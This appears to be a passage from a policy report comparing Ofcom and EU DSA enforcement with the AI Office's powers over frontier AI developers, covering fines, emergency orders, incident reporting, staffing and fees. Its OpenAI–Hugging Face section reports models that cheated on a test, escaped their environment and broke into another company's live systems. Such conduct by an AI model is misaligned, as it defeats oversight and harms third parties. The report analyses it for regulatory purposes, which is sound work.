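Early cases have also settled some legal questions. After the High Court's ruling on information requests, other companies will find it harder to refuse similar requests. Other questions are still open, including how Ofcom should calculate fees and potential fines, which Meta is challenging. If Meta wins, the threat of a fine of 10% of qualifying revenue could weaken.

Enforcement seems to work fairly well when outsiders can see the breach and the company can fix it cheaply. It is much slower when the regulator has to judge whether a company's internal systems are good enough, and most of the important duties on frontier AI developers require this kind of judgment. Early cooperation also depends on the threat of a later penalty, so companies will eventually become less willing to settle with a regulator that never completes a difficult case.

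### What the AI Office can do

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the Commission three main powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, if that information is not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk.

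The Commission can fine a provider that ignores an information request, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a required measure. As under the DSA, it must first send preliminary findings and let the provider reply. Articles 91 and 93 of the AI Act also allow the Commission to hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a formal request. If the provider offers during a dialogue about measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

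The largest difference from platform regulation is who can take a product off the market. Ofcom needs a court order to block a service, and only a national court can suspend one under the DSA. Under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model itself, although the provider can challenge the decision in the EU courts. This power makes sense for a product that may be dangerous from its first day, but it relies more on the AI Office's technical judgement.

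The power to evaluate a model is the closest equivalent to the Commission's test purchases on Temu. A regulator needs this power because it would not learn from the public version what an unreleased or heavily filtered model can do.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the document, called a "Simple request for information", was less simple than its title suggested. Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, and so has both first-hand experience and a commercial interest in the subject.

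Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects providers to have finished their preparations. In this reading, providers should already have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or as posing systemic risk, written the necessary documentation and appointed a representative. They should also have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach until August as very cooperative.

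Asking many providers for information at once is a sensible first step because the AI Office can compare their answers and see whose evidence looks weak. The length of the later stages is more worrying. Even if the Commission had opened a formal case on the day it sent the requests, the case would end in August 2028 if it took as long as X's, or in December 2028 if it took as long as AliExpress's. The model under investigation would probably be several generations old by then.

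### Fines on frontier developers

Collecting fines should be much easier for the AI Office than it has been for Ofcom. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they are well known. Most of the leading developers sell subscriptions or business services in Europe, so they have revenue and customers there that they want to keep. In its letter, Ofcom says it expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, and to have UK assets it can pursue if they do not. Fines would be harder to collect from a developer with no European business, or from a small one that releases its weights for free.

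A fine that a company is certain to pay can still be too small or too late to change its decision. Suppose, as an invented example, that a €300 million precaution would prevent a 1% chance of an accident causing €50 billion of damage. The expected damage is €500 million, so the precaution is worth its cost to society. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million under the AI Act's model rules. If it expects a 40% chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine is €240 million, and skipping the precaution looks cheaper. If it would pay two years later and discounts money by 10% a year, the expected fine is worth only about €198 million today.

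The developer would also suffer from the accident itself, through lawsuits and lost customers. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and the damage to everyone else could be far greater. The developer may also believe the risk is worth taking to release its model before a competitor does.

A late order against a marketplace that sells dangerous toys can still protect next year's customers. But once an AI developer's model weights have been stolen, ordering it to improve security does not bring them back, and a fine may at most make other developers more careful.

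The AI Office should therefore concentrate on breaches that happen before any harm, such as a missing safety report, a promised evaluation that the developer did not run, or a refusal to give testers access. These are quicker to prove than an inadequate safeguard, and the developer can still correct them. The penalty also has to be large enough to matter to a frontier developer. A charge of £200 a day would not be, while the DSA's maximum of 5% of average daily turnover would cost a developer with a turnover of €20 billion about €2.7 million a day. Article 101 of the AI Act provides for fines but not daily penalties, which makes it easier for a developer to delay.

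## How regulators learn of an incident and how fast they can act

The Commission's first three fines under the DSA took an average of almost two years, which is far too slow to limit harm that spreads in hours. To do that, a regulator has to learn of the harm quickly and be able to order a temporary fix before it finishes its case. Two incidents in 2026 show that regulators are far from able to do this. In January, users of X made millions of sexualised images with Grok in public view, and X changed the product before Ofcom or the Commission ordered anything. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and a politician complained that the EU had found out from a blog post.

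### The Grok images in sequence

X users could post a photo of a real person with a request such as "put her in underwear", and Grok's account would reply publicly with an altered picture. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a statistical model to estimate a total of 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

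- **31 December 2025:** The flood begins after Elon Musk shares a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI*.
- **3 January 2026:** X gives its first official response. It threatens to suspend users who prompt illegal images and announces no change to Grok (Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026)).
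- **5 January:** Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain how it is protecting UK users.
- **8 January:** X restricts the feature for the first time.
- **10 and 11 January:** Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok.
- **12 January:** Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X.
- **14 January:** X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users (Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).
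- **26 January:** The Commission opens formal proceedings against X.
- **26 March:** A court in Amsterdam orders X and xAI to stop.
- **14 October:** Ofcom narrows its investigation to illegal content.
- **2 December:** An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent takes effect.

Ofcom moved quickly for a regulator, but X's first restriction still came three days after Ofcom's first contact. At the Center's average rate of about 273,000 images a day, Grok would have made over 800,000 more images in that time.

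### What X changed and what a court ordered

X made its January changes under pressure from several authorities. Two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had just opened its case, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on the same day as X's main changes. Nobody can say how much each contributed. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X announced further safeguards, so the threat of losing a market may have had some effect.

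The changes were also incomplete. Engadget noted that the standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after 14 January. On the day the Commission opened its case, an official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

The binding order came from a civil court. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, sued together with a victim support fund because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the judgment as the first time a European court had imposed such an injunction on an AI image generator. xAI had argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users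 did, according to *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

The court banned the use of Grok to undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and banned X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still use it to make illegal content. Both companies had to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied. The penalty was €100,000 a day for each defendant. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports a cap of €10 million, which one defendant would reach after 100 days.

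A charity obtained an order 85 days after the flood began, while two regulators with much heavier penalties were still collecting evidence. The comparison is not entirely fair to the regulators, because the judge had to decide whether particular conduct was unlawful in the Netherlands, whereas Ofcom and the Commission have to judge whether X's risk assessments and systems were good enough. But it suggests that an emergency power should depend on the harm itself, and that regulators should review the company's risk assessments later.

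When Ofcom updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) in October, it had been investigating for 275 days. It was still gathering evidence and had not said whether it had grounds for a provisional notice. It aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

The Commission's case was also undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle reviewed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Part of the case concerns early warning. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X may have breached its duty to assess Grok's functions before launching them and to send the Commission the assessment. The Commission had sent X questions about Grok as early as September 2025, according to the text of its announcement on IT-Online.

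Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that the Commission should make clear that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their reports. If this is right, the law already required X to give regulators the warning they needed, and X failed to do so.

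The EU changed the law faster than the Commission could apply it. The December ban came into force while the January case was still open. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than enforcing existing ones. But in a future case, the ban would let the Commission ask whether a product makes these images, which is much easier to establish than whether its maker assessed the risk diligently.

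### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not the Grok app

When Grok posted an altered photo on X, other users could see it, so the OSA's duties on illegal content applied to X. The duties did not apply when someone made the same image in the standalone Grok app, if Grok did not search the web and the app had no way to share the image with its other users.

Ofcom (2026) explained in February that this was why it could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images. It could only consider whether xAI had broken a separate rule, which requires services that publish pornography to check users' ages. That rule protects children who might see an image but does not protect the woman depicted in it.

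Other laws filled part of the gap. The Information Commissioner's Office began investigating X and xAI over their use of personal data, including whether Grok had suitable safeguards. From 6 February, it was a crime in the UK to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent.

heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* points out that the Commission similarly had no direct power over Grok as an AI system in January, because the AI Act was not yet fully in force. The Commission therefore had to proceed through X.

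### Emergency powers

Both platform laws allow temporary action before a case ends, but they differ in what the regulator must prove and who receives the order.

| Power | Who decides | What the regulator needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA interim measures | The Commission | An apparent breach, and urgency because users risk serious damage | The platform must act for a set period, which the Commission can renew |
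| DSA crisis mechanism | The Commission, if the board of national regulators recommends it | Extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health | The largest services must assess their contribution to the threat and choose measures against it |
| OSA interim order | A court, if Ofcom applies | A likely breach, and harm too serious to wait for the investigation to end | Payment firms, advertisers or internet providers must cut the service off |

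Interim measures under Article 70 of the DSA look like the best fit for Grok. The Commission needs only a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning evidence that points to a breach before a full investigation. However, the text in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* refers to serious damage "for the recipients of the service", which may not cover a woman who has never used X but whose photo a stranger uploads. The Commission could reply that many of the targets did use X, as did the people who came across the images.

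When the Commission opened the Grok case, it warned that it might impose interim measures if X did not make "meaningful adjustments". It does not appear to have imposed such measures under Article 70 on X or any other company. It came close in April 2024, when it threatened to suspend the rewards in TikTok Lite, according to heise online's *DSA*. TikTok suspended them itself within days. TikTok's later settlement also bars it from launching a substitute programme, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*. The threat probably worked because the feature was new, available in only two EU countries and easy to switch off.

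The Commission is less hesitant in competition law. On 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp while it continued to investigate, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*. It has had the power to issue such orders for over twenty years and knows what evidence a court will expect. Even so, the urgent order came about eight months after Meta introduced the policy restricting their access in October 2025.

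The crisis mechanism in Article 36 of the DSA is for emergencies such as wars and pandemics. Measures can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. The Grok images would be hard to classify as a threat to public security or public health, and the Commission does not appear to have ever used the mechanism.

In its letter of 6 October, the UK regulator Ofcom mentions no case in which it has obtained an interim order. The lower evidence requirements Ofcom wants would not have made such an order suitable for Grok, because these orders are addressed to other companies, not to the platform itself. A court could have made advertisers leave X or internet providers block it, but could not have used this power to make X switch off image editing. Blocking X would have cut millions of people off from a social network because of one feature, and Ofcom has said it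 is unlikely to use blocking routinely, given the effect on free expression. X's announcement of 14 January would also have made it harder to show that a breach was continuing.

Ofcom has suggested that it could be given the power to order temporary action itself, which would be much more useful here. Parliament could let Ofcom suspend a single feature for 14 days if there were strong evidence of serious and continuing harm, and require a court to approve any extension. If Ofcom suspended X's image editor by mistake, users would lose that feature for 14 days.

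A power like this would suit AI models that run on their developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw one function and leave the rest running. The EU goes further by letting the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases before opening proceedings.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Everyone could see what Grok was doing. A frontier developer's most serious incidents may happen during internal testing, where outsiders see nothing.

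In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to cheat on the test. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) calls the incident the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

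Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission did not gain the power to fine providers until days after OpenAI's statement, but OpenAI had already had a duty to report serious incidents for almost a year.

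The complaint does not prove that OpenAI broke that duty, because a report to the AI Office could be confidential and a member of Parliament might not know about it. But the public had no way to tell whether the reporting system had worked. OpenAI also had a practical reason to disclose the incident, because Hugging Face could have disclosed it first. If a model escaped but reached only its developer's own systems, there would be no outside victim to report it.

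### The duty to report, and the channels for everyone else

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act gives no number of days for these reports. The Code of Practice does, counting from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

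| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber attack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The developer then has to send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI signed the whole Code, so its first report on the Hugging Face break-in was due within five days if the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

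These deadlines would be too long for an incident like the one involving Grok's image tool. Even if the duty had covered the tool and xAI had known of the problem on 31 December, a report on fundamental rights would have been due on 15 January, the day after X announced its main changes. A short alert within a day, followed by the analysis, would be more useful while harm is still spreading.

The definition also seems to require that the harm has already happened, so it may not cover a model that escapes its test environment but is caught before it does any damage. A regulator would want to hear about such an escape because the developer can still fix the problem. The AI Office could ask for a brief report of every escape, harmful or not. Some reports would be false alarms, but only a handful of companies would be sending them.

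Neither platform law has a general reporting duty like the one in Article 55. The DSA requires hosting services to tell the police or courts if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. For most other harms, Ofcom and the Commission depend on complaints, journalists, researchers and their own requests for information.

高 describes three channels that the AI Office has also opened for outsiders. Any person or organisation can complain about a suspected breach that falls within the Office's exclusive responsibility. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report the model's provider for not meeting its duties on matters such as documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. People who work with AI providers can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

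Hugging Face could have used the public complaint channel in July because, as the victim, it knew something had happened. For a model that its developer uses only internally, the whistleblower tool matters most, since perhaps only a few dozen employees would know about a failed test. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. This helps protect employees from dismissal, but they may still hesitate to report a result if so few people had access to it that the company could guess who reported it.

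### AI powers in the UK's cyber security bill

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly covers essential services, data centres and their suppliers. As introduced in November 2025, it would require these organisations to report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72. An electricity company would have one day to report a cyber attack, compared with five days for an AI developer that has signed the EU's Code.

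The clause that the government tabled in October 2026 would extend the bill to AI companies. According to Smith, ministers could inspect these companies, test their products, require developers to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. AI is linked to cyber security through the supply chain. If an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as critical suppliers. That could include a developer whose freely published model someone else has built on.

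The clause creates a power over AI developers anywhere in the world, and Smith's main objection is that Parliament had almost no time to examine it. The government added it at the last stage at which substantial amendments were possible, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real opportunity for scrutiny in either House. By comparison, Ofcom took 457 days to introduce one measure against intimate images.

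The case for such a power is still strong. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the government would want to know how the models escaped and whether British infrastructure was at risk. Without a legal power, it would depend on the developer's cooperation to find out. If ministers mean to hold the power in reserve, it can be broad as long as the conditions for using it are narrow.

Smith also fears that regulation will delay Britain's access to new models, including ones that help defenders find security flaws. Research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites, found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain at least part of its 7%. The four-point gap between the UK and the EU is a better guide to how many more releases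 developers might delay or withhold under a stricter regime, though the AI Act is only one of many differences between the two.

The clause had not settled the matter by November, when the Commons business committee still listed statutory access to models among the safeguards the UK lacked. UK ministers could accept limits like those the AI Act places on the Commission's evaluations and still act on the day of an incident, if they had to give written reasons immediately and a judge reviewed their order within a week or two.

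## Staff, money and technical knowledge inside the regulator

A regulator can use an emergency power well only if its staff can tell what has gone wrong and how serious it is. When the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 people, according to Stan. Ofcom and the Commission's DSA teams are larger, and both can recover their costs from the companies they supervise.

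### How many people do the work

Ofcom and the European Commission count their staff differently. Ofcom's reply in *Freedom of Information request* (2025) gives the number of people in its Online Safety Group. That figure probably excludes its enforcement team, because an earlier count of 189 posts for 2023/24 excluded legal, enforcement and research staff, as the minister Feryal Clark explained in the parliamentary answer *Ofcom* (2025). The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives full-time equivalents and includes only the supervision that company fees pay for.

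Sources give several figures for the AI Office's staff. Before the powers began, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan's figure of 36 is probably for the same unit, counted differently or at a different time. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined figure for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit.

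The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies and tests advanced models but has no power to regulate them. The figures on AISI come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

| Organisation | Staff | Date | What the figure counts | What they supervise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 283 | 30 November 2025 | People in the Online Safety Group | More than 100,000 services |
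| Commission, DSA | About 138 | Average for 2025 | Full-time equivalents on fee-funded supervision | 24 very large services at the end of 2025 |
| AI Office | 71 | August 2026 | Compliance and safety units together | General-purpose models and some AI systems |
| AI Office | 36 | July 2026 | Evaluation unit | Models with systemic risk |
| UK AISI | About 250 | August 2025 | All staff, about 90 of them technical | Nothing |

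Ofcom has more than 350 services to regulate for each person in its group, while the Commission had nearly six full-time staff per very large service. To keep that ratio for the 28 services now in the top tier, the Commission would need about 161 full-time staff.

Ofcom's ratio means it has to choose its cases. Hoddinott reports in *'It's harrowing'* that in early 2026 Ofcom had about 50 people in online safety enforcement and about 70 working with companies on compliance. Suzanne Cater, Ofcom's director of enforcement, said she could keep 200 more people busy for ten years pursuing every breach, but did not think this would be an effective use of resources.

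The AI Office supervises far fewer companies, but each model takes much more work. As a rough illustration, if five developers each released a major new model every five months, there would be 12 models a year, and the 36-person unit would have three staff-years for each. Divided equally among the four risks in the Code of Practice, that is about nine months of one person's work per risk. The same people may also have to read incident reports and the answers to the information requests that the AI Office sent in August.

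The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in the compliance and safety units during 2027, which would bring the total to roughly 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. These numbers can only be rough, because nobody yet knows how much work an AI Act case will take. But the current team looks small even if most developers cooperate.

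### What Ofcom gained by starting early

The UK government confirmed in 2020 that it would make Ofcom the online safety regulator, three years before the OSA became law. By July 2023 Ofcom had recruited 346 people for the work, according to Civil Service World's *New online safety regime will cost £169m, Ofcom says*. Ofcom had spent about £56 million by the end of the 2022/23 financial year. Some of the recruits came from large technology companies, whose job cuts made hiring easier (Bicheno, *Online safety role leads to Ofcom hiring frenzy*, 2024).

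This preparation allowed Ofcom to open its first consultation within two weeks of the Act becoming law. The UK also had survey data from before the duties began. The National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) reports that 68% of internet users aged 13 to 17 had experienced at least one potential online harm in the previous four weeks. An AI regulator could collect similar baselines in its early years, such as how often models escape from test environments.

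The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, concluded that Ofcom had made a good start. But it warned that Ofcom had not secured the money for the extra staff it needed, and that most of the services it would regulate had no presence in the UK. It also found that the government's repeated changes to the bill's scope and timetable had hindered Ofcom's preparations, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom's online safety preparedness efforts hobbled by government*.

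Ofcom hired early but still faced later delays because it had to consult on its codes and wait for Parliament. In 2024/25 it used more temporary staff to fill short-term skills gaps in online safety.

A regulator may also need different people to enforce rules than to write them. In July 2026 Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told ministers that a review was examining the balance between policy, compliance and enforcement as companies bring more court cases (*Response from Sir Ian Cheshire to DSIT ministers*, 2026). A frontier AI regulator should hire some investigators and litigators before its powers begin, even though they will have few cases at first.

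The AI Office also had time to prepare, but starting early helps only if the regulator can hire during that time. The Office launched in 2024, two years before its enforcement powers began, and used some of that time to organise the Code of Practice. In autumn 2025, Transformer found that the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

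### How the DSA fee works

The DSA makes very large platforms and search engines pay for their own supervision. The Commission's fee regulation, which Eurlexa reproduces, starts from the estimated cost of the next year's work:

1. The Commission divides the estimated cost by the number of designated services to get a basic amount, taking into account how many days each service was designated.
2. It adjusts the basic amount in proportion to each service's average monthly users in the EU.
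3. It limits the total for each company to 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income in the previous year.

For services designated all year, a simplified version of the formula is:

fee = (total cost ÷ number of services) × (the service's users ÷ average users per service)

Suppose supervision costs €6 million and three companies each run one service, with 50 million, 100 million and 250 million users. The basic amount is €2 million per service and the average service has 133.3 million users, so the fees before the cap are €0.75 million, €1.5 million and €3.75 million. If the company with the largest service had a net income of €5 billion, its fee is capped at 0.05% of that, or €2.5 million. The remaining €1.25 million of its share has to come from another source.

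Because this cap is based on net income, or profit, a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. That would be a serious weakness in a levy on AI developers, since a company can develop frontier models while making a loss.

The Commission charged companies a total of €54.8 million in 2025 to cover its work in 2026, and all of them paid by the deadline. A levy on frontier developers should likewise avoid the trouble Ofcom has had collecting fines.

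The fee has been less effective at getting staff hired on time. The Commission expected fee-funded supervision to cost €58.2 million in 2025 but spent €42.6 million. About half of the difference was lower spending on staff. The Commission recruited 80 people that year, but later than planned.

### The court rulings on the fee

Meta and TikTok challenged the fees they had to pay for 2023. The Commission had counted users to calculate the fees, with help from two analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, according to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). The Commission attached its counting method to each company's fee decision.

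In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a type of EU legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. But it found no error in the companies' obligation to pay. It kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments become final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly.

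Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the court did not decide whether it is fair to rely on outside estimates of user numbers. Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) report in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* that the Commission then gave less priority to setting a method for calculating user numbers. By the end of March 2026, both judgments were under appeal and companies had eleven fee cases in progress, including challenges by Google, Amazon and Zalando.

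The fees in dispute cannot exceed 0.05% of a company's profit. The companies may care more about the user count than the money, because the count also determines who enters the DSA's top tier. A levy on AI developers would be safer from legal challenge if the legislation itself defined the number used to calculate it and companies already had to report that number.

### Ofcom's fee on revenue

Until 2026 Ofcom paid for its online safety work out of the money it collects for radio spectrum licences. The work cost £88.8 million in 2025/26, up from £71.6 million the year before, according to *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). The OSA requires Ofcom to recover these costs from companies, but Ofcom could not charge them until it had a statement of charging principles in force. It published that statement in March 2026, more than two years after the Act became law.

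The fee depends on qualifying worldwide revenue, the same measure that limits Ofcom's fines. A company must pay if that revenue is at least £250 million, unless its relevant UK revenue is below £10 million. Ofcom charges every liable company the same percentage, which it expects to be between 0.02% and 0.03%, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. A company with £20 billion of qualifying revenue would therefore pay £4 million to £6 million a year, whether or not it made a profit. Ofcom may charge only enough to recover its costs.

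Most of the 100,000 services pay nothing, including many of the small sites that Ofcom has spent time investigating. Large companies may reasonably object to paying for cases against others, but the small sites could not fund the system, and a flat charge might drive harmless forums to close.

The process also gave Ofcom the revenue figures it needs to work out the maximum fine for each large company, as Ofcom explained to the House of Lords committee in October.

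### A levy for the AI Office

The AI Act has no comparable levy on model developers, so the AI Office depends on the EU budget and competes for money with everything else the EU funds. ChatGPT's designation will make OpenAI liable for the DSA fee, but the Commission can spend that money only on DSA supervision, not on testing OpenAI's models under the AI Act. The Commission also had no plans for a levy under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

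Ofcom's fee model would suit frontier AI better than the DSA's because it charges a share of revenue instead of profit. At 0.025%, a developer with revenue of €20 billion would pay €5 million a year. Five such developers would pay €25 million, more than half of the €46.5 million in funding that Transformer reports for the AI Office. A revenue-based fee would raise little from a well-funded laboratory that has few customers or gives its models away, so the law could set a minimum fee based on research spending.

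A regulator funded by five companies may become reluctant to upset them. The safest approach is to base its budget on the expected work and make the fees compulsory, so that no company can reduce the budget by complaining. If a company leaves the market, the EU could cover the gap for a year before raising the others' fees.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

In 2025, the AI Office advertised jobs with salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. These are good salaries in most of Europe, but leading AI companies offer packages worth millions to technical staff. Hiring is also difficult because the Commission accepts only EU citizens, is under pressure to balance nationalities, and can take months to make an appointment. Some applicants accept other jobs while they wait.

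AISI has had fewer of these problems. It pays more than normal civil service salaries and can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. Its recruits include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's funding. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025.

Matching company pay across a whole team is unrealistic. Forty specialists at €1 million each would cost €40 million a year, or 86% of the AI Office's €46.5 million. A regulator could pay well above its usual scale for a few senior technical posts and offer other specialists things that companies may not, such as access to several developers' models and influence over safety rules. Faster hiring would probably help as much as higher salaries, since the DSA teams had the money for more staff in 2025 but hired late.

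The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but it still needs its own technical staff to decide what to test, notice when an evaluation is weak and defend the result against a developer's researchers. Without such staff, the office could end up accepting the developer's definitions, as some company-paid auditors have done under the DSA.

### Should the people who test models also enforce the law?

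AISI can test models but cannot punish anyone, while the AI Office can do both. Separating testing from enforcement has advantages. A developer may discuss an embarrassing test result more openly with scientists who cannot fine it, and scientists may prefer research to preparing legal cases. A separate institute can also choose its methods without worrying about which result would help an investigation.

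A developer's cooperation with AISI lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. AISI cannot order the developer to delay a release, even if it finds a serious danger, and UK law gives no other regulator duties to enforce on frontier AI developers. Separating evaluation from enforcement makes more sense when there is an enforcer to receive the evidence.

The EU has partly separated the two jobs within the AI Office, where the European Commission lists "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance" as different units. For the DSA, the Commission also gets technical support from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which is part of its research service. In 2025 the Commission spent €1 million of fee money on that support, compared with €5 million on expertise from the EU's intellectual property office. This suggests that a regulator can have a separate technical body and still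 give it a small share of the budget.

A reasonable arrangement for frontier AI would give evaluators their own leadership and protected funding, while a different team decides whether a company has broken the law. The law would require developers to give the evaluators access, and the evaluators would have to pass on any evidence of serious danger. Some developers would speak less freely if their answers could lead to a fine. That would be a loss, but a regulator with the right to test the model would depend less on what developers choose to say.

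## Regulating companies based abroad

A regulator's right to test a model is of little use if the developer is abroad and ignores the request. The leading frontier developers are mostly American or Chinese, so any British or European regulator will face this problem. Ofcom and the European Commission already have some experience of it from regulating online platforms. A few American sites have openly refused to obey Ofcom, and the US government has responded to EU regulation with visa bans and threats of trade measures.

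### How the laws reach foreign companies

Coverage under both platform laws depends on where a service's users are. The DSA applies to services offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based, if they have a substantial connection to the EU, such as a significant number of users there. A provider with no EU establishment must appoint a legal representative in a member state, whom the authorities can hold liable. The OSA also covers foreign services with a significant number of UK users, but it does not require a representative. The AI Act is similar to the DSA. It applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, and providers from outside the EU generally need a representative.

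Ofcom's claim to jurisdiction over 4chan, an American message board, shows how the test works in practice. According to a US judgment excerpted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), 4chan had told advertisers that it had over 20 million visitors a month and that more than 7% of its users were in the UK, or about 1.4 million people. It would be hard for 4chan to argue that it has no connection with Britain when it uses its British audience to sell advertising.

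### 4chan's lawsuit

In April 2025 Ofcom ordered 4chan to hand over its written assessment of the risks from illegal content. 4chan did not, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus daily penalties that eventually reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for having no age checks, according to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026).

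4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, arguing that its demands violated their constitutional rights. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. US law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from civil suits. It makes an exception for commercial activity, but the judge held that this did not apply because Ofcom was regulating, which private businesses do not do.

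Ofcom won, but the judgment may be more useful to 4chan. The judge observed that Ofcom would probably need an American court to collect its fines, and that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. They may also refuse to enforce foreign penalties even when no constitutional right is at stake. He did not decide whether the fines violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and his remarks about enforcement do not bind later courts because he did not need them to reach his decision.

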